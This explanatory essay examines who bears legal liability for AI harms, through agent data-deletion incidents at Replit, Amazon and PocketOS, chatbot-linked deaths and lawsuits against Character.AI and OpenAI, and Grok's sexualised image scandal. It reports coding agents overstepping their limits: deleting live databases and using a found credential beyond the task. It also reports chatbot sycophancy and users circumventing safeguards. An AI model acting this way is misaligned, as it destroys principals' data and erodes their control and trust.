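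SaaStr considered the shared database the biggest problem and partly admitted fault for never having imagined that testing and live use would share one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible" (Fortune (2025)). He also promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. His post did not mention the company that trained the underlying model. Replit's main remedy was to have the agent work on a development database, where a mistake does not directly change live data, so the fix does not depend on the agent following instructions more reliably. The other remedy was a mode in which the agent only plans, but SaaStr noted that this would not enforce a freeze once somebody switched the agent back to making changes.

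The Amazon case is harder to judge because accounts of its cause conflict. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

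Both accounts could be accurate. The permissions made a deletion possible, but they don't explain why the tool would delete a working system in order to change it. An engineer with the same access might have done the same, though Amazon gave no evidence of how often engineers do. Amazon also had a commercial interest in where the blame fell, since it sells Kiro by subscription and had set a target for 80% of its own developers to use it every week. Calling the cause "user error" protected the product by blaming an employee whom the company had encouraged to use it. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", which would mean that management had been careless.

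A similar argument followed in March 2026, after failures on Amazon's shopping site. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a run of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting (Fortune (2026)). Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer in that incident had followed bad advice the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. It also denied a report that senior engineers would have to approve junior engineers' AI-assisted changes, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*. If Amazon's version is right, this failure resembled the Air Canada case more than the Kiro one, because a person read a wrong answer and acted on it.

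### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to run their bookings. On April 24, 2026, it was using Cursor, a coding product, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses. The agent used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which took nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold the live database. Railway kept the backups with the volume, so they were lost too.

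The next morning, customers arrived at rental counters where the staff had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data.

This is close to the invented hospital case in which the agent got past an approval step with a password it had found. Crane printed the agent's explanation, which listed the rules it had broken, and called it a confession. The explanation is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model asked to explain a mistake will generate a plausible account. The rule it quoted most fully dealt with destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and did not literally cover storage at a hosting company. But nobody had asked for a deletion, and no reasonable reading of the task included deleting a volume.

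Even so, Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups, and left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article. He mentioned Claude's quality mainly to head off the reply that PocketOS should have paid for a better model. Cursor advertised protections against destructive actions. Crane argued that written instructions to a model are only advice, so the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits.

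Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full control. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists limit which workspace or project a token can reach. They might not have helped much, because a token for managing a live product's web addresses could apparently still have deleted that product's data. Railway's website already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the same command sent by a program took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a week after the incident that both routes now allow 48 hours. This protects data whether the deletion comes from any AI model, a badly written script or a thief.

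### Why the deployer usually pays

The first reason is that the customer has a contract with the deployer or has otherwise dealt with it directly. Moffatt bought tickets from Air Canada and may never have learned who supplied its chatbot. To sue the supplier, Moffatt would have had to identify it, get evidence about how the chatbot worked and establish that the supplier owed a duty of care to a passenger it had no relationship with, which is too much work to recover $650.

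Deployers also decide what an agent can access, and permissions leave clearer evidence than a model's tendencies do. An investigator can look up what permissions an account had on a given day. To show that the model was at fault, the investigator would need to know how often it deletes data under similar conditions and whether a competing model does so less often. Only the developer is likely to have enough data for that.

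The developers' terms leave most of the risk with the customer. Under their standard business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic supply the service "as is", make the customer responsible for checking outputs and typically cap damages at about what the customer paid over the previous year. A start-up that loses its database can therefore recover little from the developer, even if the model behaved badly. Developers choose these terms and have changed them under pressure. In 2023, when business customers worried about copyright suits, both companies promised to defend them against such claims. They have made no comparable general promise about deleted data. A contract binds only the parties to it, so it would not stop an injured stranger from suing the developer.

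Most of the losses were also small or recoverable, and the companies that caused them had reputations to protect. Replit and Railway changed their products within days, without an order from a court or regulator. If the data had been permanently lost, the customers would have had a much stronger reason to sue everyone involved.

### When liability reaches the supplier

*Mobley v. Workday*, an American employment case, shows that a supplier cannot always rely on its customer to take the blame. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday answered that it was not an employer and did not make hiring decisions.

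In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let claims of race, age and disability discrimination against Workday proceed. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, rejecting candidates, which could make Workday their legal agent and directly liable. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. In May 2025 she also allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that Workday's software discriminated.

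The decision reaches one step up the supply chain and may reach no further. Workday built its product for hiring, so its position is closer to Replit's than to that of a company that trains a general-purpose model. Lin distinguished Workday's tools from software such as spreadsheets, whose makers take over no part of hiring. A model developer would argue that its model is more like a spreadsheet, since the customer decides what to use it for.

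The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects in products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces left unclear whether software counted as a product. The new one explicitly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's device or the supplier's servers, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

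The directive also covers the makers of components. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the victim can claim against either maker or both, and each is liable for the full amount. A language model inside a coding agent would probably qualify as a component. The model's developer could not use its contract terms to exclude the victim's claim, because the directive forbids this. It would have a defence if it showed that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product maker's instructions. Anthropic, for example, could point to how Cursor had connected the model to its tools. Makers of free, open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for any defect that results.

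If a developer is based outside the EU, victims can claim compensation from the importer or the developer's authorised representative. A business that only uses an AI product is not a manufacturer, though it can become one by substantially modifying the product or selling it under its own name. This roughly reverses the pattern in the chatbot cases, because the directive would cover the companies that made a standard chatbot and its model but usually not a clinic that bought the chatbot.

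But the directive leaves out nearly all the losses in this section. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes data that the owner uses professionally, even if the owner also uses them privately. PocketOS and SaaStr could not claim for their databases. Someone whose agent erased family photographs could claim, unless the photographs could be restored from a backup for free. The directive does not cover purely financial losses such as Moffatt's, or discrimination by itself.

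The directive matters most for accidents that injure people. In the hospital case, the patients' families could use it to sue the software firm and probably the developer. They would have to show that the product was defective and caused the deaths, but a court could presume either point if the families showed that it was likely and technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove. Such claims would give a developer a financial reason to change how it trains models, although the directive does not limit training.

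### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and others don't have to take a more expensive one. This is a better reason to hold deployers responsible than that they are the easiest to sue.

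The deletions support placing responsibility on deployers. Replit separated its testing and live databases, Amazon required review by a second person, and Railway made deletions by programs subject to the same delay as deletions by people. These changes took days or weeks and did not require anyone to understand why a model had acted as it did. To prevent the deletions by changing the model, a developer would have to make it reliably avoid destructive shortcuts across millions of different tasks. The developer might not know how to do this, and even a large improvement would leave some failures. Deployers also know things that the developer does not, such as which database runs the rental counters.

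But the deployer cannot inspect or retrain the model. It can test the product on the cases it thinks of, but it cannot see the training data or check whether a quirk in one task reflects a general tendency. The developer may also replace the model with a new version a few months later. If a model tends to use any credential it finds, thousands of deployers, many of them small firms like PocketOS, have to protect themselves against the same tendency. Even if each precaution is cheap, together they could cost more than one improvement by the developer. As with child-resistant packaging, the producer may be able to prevent the harm most cheaply because it acts once for everyone.

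"The deployer" is also too broad a label for the party that could most easily limit the damage. Here that was Railway, which was not using AI for the task at all. PocketOS could have stored its token more carefully, but Crane did not know what the token could do. If the company nearest to the customer had to pay, PocketOS would have paid for a weakness in Railway's system and been left to recover the money from Railway.

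The case for blaming the deployer and its suppliers is strong when an agent takes an action known to be destructive on a system that somebody controls, because they can require a delay or a second approval before a delete command runs. The case is weaker for chatbots, since any sentence could be wrong and no one can review them all in advance. The easy precaution there is to use a more limited tool, as Los Angeles did, or no tool at all. The case also weakens as agents get better at finding ways around restrictions. Railway can delay deletions on its own servers, but not on every other service whose password an agent might find.

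## Deaths after conversations with chatbots

The company that develops a chatbot is often also the one that deploys it. When someone dies after long conversations with such a chatbot, people therefore argue over how much the death was due to the user's own decision and how much to the way the company built the product.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using it shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, says his mental health declined severely soon afterwards. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October, Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology.

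Garcia's claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She argued that the company designed its characters to pass for real people, including a lover, and released them to teenagers despite known dangers. The defendants replied that the chatbot was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected its output, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

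The first reply matters because American product liability law covers products but generally not services or ideas. In 1991, a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a mushroom encyclopaedia whose errors had poisoned two readers. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway made a similar distinction, treating the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions in it, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model. A missing age check is plainly a design choice, but a character's declaration of love is both an expression and the kind of sentence the company trained the model to produce.

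Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises her ruling on speech. If a higher court agrees with the critics, legislators will face the same free-speech obstacle that kept Congress from regulating violent entertainment after Columbine.

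Conway dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the others proceed, including claims against Google for its alleged role in developing the app. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, before any jury or appeals court had considered the case. Character.AI had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats in November 2025, without a court order.

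### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it about suicide. He died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, alleging wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. To win the design claim, they have to prove several points, and OpenAI has a counterargument to most of them.

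They first have to establish that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI has called it a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). (Companies in its position may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's posts.)

A manufacturer is also responsible for foreseeable uses of its product, including foreseeable misuse. American courts have held since the late 1960s, for example, that carmakers must design for crashes even though they don't intend their cars to crash. In November 2025 OpenAI answered that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Its terms of use required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards or using the service for self-harm.

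The terms are a weak defence on this point, because a company that prohibits a use has evidently thought of it. OpenAI also had reason to know that teenagers used ChatGPT, since Pew Research had found that twice as many teenagers used it for schoolwork in 2024 as in 2023. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued.

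The parents then need to identify a safer design that OpenAI could feasibly have used. They point to its existing block on requests for copyrighted material, which OpenAI chose not to apply to conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Such a block could also cut off a person who had nobody else to talk to. OpenAI says ChatGPT urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, which it could not have done if it had ended the conversation at the first mention of self-harm. Under California law, if the parents show that the design caused the death, OpenAI has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

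Other families suing OpenAI object to more of the design. In a petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), their lawyers list a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, prompts to keep talking, round-the-clock availability and "heightened sycophancy" (a tendency to agree with and flatter the user). OpenAI could switch off the memory or limit session length without retraining the model, but sycophancy comes largely from training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model at issue in these cases, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings had contributed to the problem.

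A court can compare two versions of a model on the same conversations to judge whether a safer one was feasible. Developers may object that there is no part to redesign because nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of the model, but the comparison doesn't require that. OpenAI published such a comparison in October 2025, in which mental-health experts found that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm than GPT-4o. This is decent evidence that a safer model was feasible, at least by then. It is also a reason not to treat these deaths as an argument against training stronger models, because the newer and more capable model did better.

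Causation is probably the parents' hardest step. They have to show that their son would have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently, and OpenAI says he had thought about suicide for years before he used it. Even if they show this, their claim could still fail, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's conduct and a death. Courts have made exceptions, for instance when the defendant had custody of the person or caused the state of mind that led to the suicide. The families' best reply is that the company should have designed ChatGPT to guard against this very act.

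California allows juries to divide responsibility in strict liability cases, so a jury could assign part of it to the boy and part to the company, much as the Florida jury did with Tesla and its driver. A finding of misuse could therefore reduce the award without eliminating it.

The case has moved slowly. On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped it with eleven others and paused them all until another judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping, and Raine's father opposed it. Lawyers filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the group. KQED reported on December 1 that families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

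### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school before dying by suicide. OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025. The company banned her account but did not tell the police.

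OpenAI said after the attack that the conversations had not met its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious harm to others. It also found that the attacker had opened a second account after it banned her first. A ban is the usual way to cut off someone's access, but this one did not keep her from using the product.

On September 21, British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. The province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). It alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. That allegation rests on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia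 Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026, summarizing the Guardian's reporting). Thirty witnesses to the shooting had announced their own suits a few weeks earlier. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for those suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

American law generally does not require people to warn of a crime that somebody else may commit. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person their patient seriously threatens. OpenAI is not a therapist, and it is unclear whether Van Rootselaar named anyone she meant to attack. But if the whistleblowers are right, some of OpenAI's staff foresaw the danger.

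OpenAI has a stronger position in a suit brought by the widow of a victim of the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI's exposure in the two cases gives companies an awkward incentive to look less closely at users' conversations, because doing so reduces their legal exposure. A law that required both monitoring and warnings would remove this incentive but considerably reduce users' privacy.

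It would also produce many warnings. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Threats against others are presumably rarer, but most people who write about violence never commit any, and police could not investigate them all. It is also unclear what a call to police would have achieved in Tumbler Ridge. Local police already knew Van Rootselaar from visits over her mental health, and had removed guns from the home and later returned them. A report from OpenAI might have led them to act, or they might have filed it without acting.

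The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The order would regulate deployment rather than training, and it could not apply to copies of models that people run from published weights.

### Age checks, product law and consumer law

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Both measures change the product and, to some extent, who can use which version. In October Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, said some of the protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until they did, as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports.

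The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would mostly regulate access. It would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and would bar anyone under 18 from AI companions, the chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. It would also regulate the chatbots themselves, requiring them to disclose that they are not human, and would set criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves or others. Those penalties could influence training, since a company would want a model that reliably never does this. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in the spring of 2026, but the full Senate had not scheduled a vote by May 4, according to PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026). The ban fits Setzer's case better than Raine's, because whether it covered a boy who opens a general assistant to do his homework would depend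 on how courts read the definition of a companion.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. People could then sue over them as they would over a defective toy, a comparison Hawley makes in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), published by his office. This would settle whether AI systems are products or services but not the question of causation, because developers would be liable for a lack of reasonable care only where it was "a proximate cause of harm", a provision that Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* quotes. Developers would have to pay for harm caused by bad design, including training choices such as rewarding flattery, since training is part of how they design a model. Reason, a libertarian magazine,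 objects that developers would spend time and money on safety that they could have spent on staying ahead of other countries. That may be so, but the money would go into testing and correcting models before release, and the bill does not restrict access or training, so developers could train their next model in the meantime.

State attorneys general are suing OpenAI without waiting for Congress to act. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. Of those eight states, all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They mainly claim that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence and gave dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI collected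 children's data without proper consent.

Consumer protection law lets the states avoid much of what makes Raine hard. A state that sues over deceptive advertising generally has to show that the company misled people, but doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service also doesn't much matter. The remedy is weak, though, because a company can fix a false claim of safety by no longer making it. The states hope for more than that. Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to teenagers, and to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. A similar agreement with OpenAI would probably cover age checks and product features. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and wanted policies that apply to the whole industry.

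The states also accuse OpenAI of creating agents that broke into other companies' systems, a claim that has little to do with children. Idaho warns of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". California filed a suit in November solely over the Hugging Face breach, as Farrell (2026) reported in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*. Iowa went furthest, with a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. An order on that count could restrict what OpenAI does with a model before any customer has used it.

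## Sexualised images made with Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI develops the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X (formerly Twitter). X users can ask Grok's account to alter a photograph somebody else has posted, and it posts the result publicly. In December 2025 the company gave all X users image generation and editing features. Over the next two weeks, people used them to turn ordinary photographs of real people, mostly women but also some children, into sexualised pictures. The same group of companies had trained the model, built it into a product and run the network that spread the pictures.

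The company had some warning. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would undress women in photographs on X, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images. In August xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's own website.

### How many images

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) used data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Interest surged on the day Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find those showing women and the other to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated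 that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8 and classed 65% as sexualised, including images of men and children. From this it estimated that there were about three million sexualised images. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

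The centre's definition included swimwear and underwear, and the centre did not say how many of the images lacked the subject's consent, according to an AFP report carried by LexisNexis. With only 101 cases, chance alone could make the figure for children a fifth too high or too low, and mistakes about age could add to the error. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The sample does not support "at least", because 23,000 is a central estimate and some of the images may not meet the legal definition.

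A third count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in minimal clothing in 53% of about 20,000 images, most of them from before the surge. The exact share depends on the definition, but the number is very large in all three counts. The best evidence on consent is indirect. AI Forensics' later policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to someone else's post, so most users were probably not altering pictures of themselves.

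### Users, the feature or the model

Musk blamed users, warning on January 3 that people who made illegal content with Grok would be treated like people who uploaded it. xAI's terms already made users responsible for what they generated, and in July 2026 the company sued a user. In November, xAI said that people who tried to make sexual images of minors had broken its terms and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

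404 Media found a Telegram channel devoted to getting past Grok's restrictions, but AI Forensics found that simple requests were enough on X. Misuse by users therefore explains the requests but not why Grok fulfilled them. Prosecuting users also depends on help from the company, which reports suspected child abuse images to the American clearing house for such tips. The clearing house said that more than 90% of the company's reports lacked the information needed to act on them.

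Regulators and researchers mostly blamed the decision to release the feature on X in that state. AI Forensics argued that the company could have foreseen the misuse, and that putting Grok on X made its output public by default, within reach of more than 500 million users. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service, but Vergnolle points out that X submitted three annual reports without assessing Grok. One of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

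Virginia's attorney general went further and said that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). In Stone's terms, the harm would then be intentional rather than inadvertent. French prosecutors similarly suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.

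The remaining explanation is that image models are dangerous in themselves. A model can undress a person in a photograph because it learned in training what bodies look like, and safeguards only hide that ability. A lawsuit has accused xAI of training Grok on child abuse images. If that is true, xAI would be accountable for its training data. But removing those images might not remove the model's ability to generate similar ones, because it can combine what it learned from legal pictures of adults and of children.

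### The responses

| Date (2026) | Who acted | Measure | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 8–9 | X | Limited image requests to Grok's account to paying users | The feature |
| By January 12 | Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok | The product |
| January 12 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Began investigating X | The platform |
| January 14–15 | X | Said it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing | The feature |
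| January 26 | European Commission | Began investigating how X had handled the risks of adding Grok | The platform and the feature |
| June 11 | Canada's privacy commissioner | Found that the deepfakes broke privacy law | The company |
| July | xAI | Sued a user | The offender |
| July | Jess Asato, a British MP | Asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards | The product |
| November 23 | Virginia and Oregon | Sued Musk's companies under consumer law | Design and marketing |
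| Early December | European Union | Began applying a ban on AI "nudification" tools | The product |

The limit to paying users was X's own access rule. It cut the number of images substantially, but anyone willing to pay could still make them. Paying users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The second restriction applied to everybody, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. Musk called the British moves to ban the service "any excuse for censorship".

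Neither restriction covered Grok's own website and app, where people could make far more explicit pictures than on X. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on the website, including some of an American politician.

India came closest to questioning the technology itself. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, its government told X to remove unlawful images and punish offenders, and also ordered the company to review Grok's technology and governance and report back. Such a review could lead a developer to retrain a model, but it does not stop the developer from training a stronger one.

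The two main European investigations have been slow. In October, after X fixed a fault in its age checks, Ofcom dropped the parts of its case about children's access to pornography and concentrated on illegal content. It had still made no finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to block the site. The European Commission had not decided its case by December 3 either.

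The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, but this followed an earlier two-year investigation and was not a penalty over Grok. Regulators' complaints included X's blue checkmarks, which they considered deceptive. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is supporting X's attempt to have the fine annulled. Any fine over Grok would probably meet the same opposition.

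The images have become a financial risk even without a fine. Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock-market listing, Clubic reports.

### Why regulators left training alone

One reason to blame deployment is that better safeguards were plainly possible. On X, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from around half in AI Forensics' first sample to below 10% by January 13–14, almost certainly too fast for xAI to have trained a new image model. Meanwhile Grok's website and app, presumably running much the same technology, went on producing worse images, so the difference lay in how xAI had deployed it.

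Comparisons with rival products offer weaker support. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that Musk's companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards", which implies that competitors had kept theirs, but none of the three counts included a test of the same requests on other companies' models. OpenAI and Google prohibited sexualised edits of people who had not consented, but Wired reported in December 2025 that users had got both companies' chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures.

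Still, those companies' models were at least as good at editing photographs, so greater capability cannot explain why so many of the images came from Grok. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said that earlier nudifying tools "have never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration" that Grok had. Grok's public replies also shamed the people in the photographs and showed other users that the feature worked. A rival chatbot with equally weak filters but private conversations would have done less damage.

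The other reason is that governments already had laws about platforms and intimate images, the kind of ready-made solution that Kingdon described. Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act both require large platforms to deal with illegal content. In 2025 the British parliament had passed a law against creating intimate images without consent, and ministers brought it into force within weeks of the scandal. Virginia and Oregon used consumer law, as other states had against OpenAI. This approach also avoids some of the argument over Section 230.

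These laws also determined which company the regulators pursued. On February 3 Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, so it could examine X but not Grok's developer. In the EU, the Digital Services Act covered Grok on X but not Grok's website and app. AI Forensics urged the EU's AI Office to investigate under the AI Act, because xAI had signed a voluntary code in which it promised to identify the risk of its models producing such images. But the act's duties on developers of general-purpose models could not be enforced until August 2026, and the Commission used the Digital Services Act instead.

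Regulators seem to have chosen their target based more on the laws available to them than on the quality of the safeguards. If they had gone where safeguards were weakest, they would have started with the website and app. Existing law doesn't explain the EU's new ban, however, because legislators could write whatever rule they liked. They added the ban to the AI Act, whose prohibitions apply to supplying and using AI systems, but did not limit the training of image models. By then they had seen X reduce the problem within two weeks, which made a limit on training hard to justify.

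Vergnolle doubts that the EU needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. The record so far supports this doubt, since X made its main changes in the first half of January, before any regulator had issued a ruling. Public anger, the blocks in Asia and the threat of fines all came within days of each other, so nobody can tell which of them led X to act.

### Models that people run at home

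All the restrictions on Grok worked because one company controlled the servers. Requiring a subscription or blocking a website wouldn't work for an open-weight image model, one whose weights the developer has published, because people can run it on a home computer. They can also retrain their copies to remove any refusals.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined 24,105 nudified images and other items posted over 41 days on one board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Users produced most of the images with open models that had inadequate safeguards, and tutorials and many retrained versions made these models easy to use. Most of the victims were private individuals rather than celebrities. Only 22.6% of requests received a response, and a small group of people was especially active in supplying the images.

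That is about 590 items a day, whereas Grok produced roughly 200,000 sexualised images of women a day by the Times's estimate. The comparison is rough because it covers only one board and leaves out everything people make in private. Even so, a gap of several hundred times suggests that putting an image model into a large social network adds greatly to the harm, even where the capability is already free to download, and this is a good argument for regulating the feature.

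Remedies like those used for Grok would not help people whose pictures end up on 4chan. Governments can instead prosecute offenders and press the sites that host the images or the retrained models. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share such models, banned content depicting real people, which 404 Media called a major blow to the trade. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) told platforms they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading.

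The developer of an open-weight model can act only before release, by choosing what to train it on and whether to publish it. The argument for a training rule is therefore stronger for these models than for Grok. Such a rule could not remove the copies that people already have, and it would have to cover models small enough to run on a home computer, which a limit on training frontier models would not do.

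## State-backed hackers using Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent, and spent the next ten days investigating hackers who were using it to break into organisations' networks and steal data. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking, according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*.

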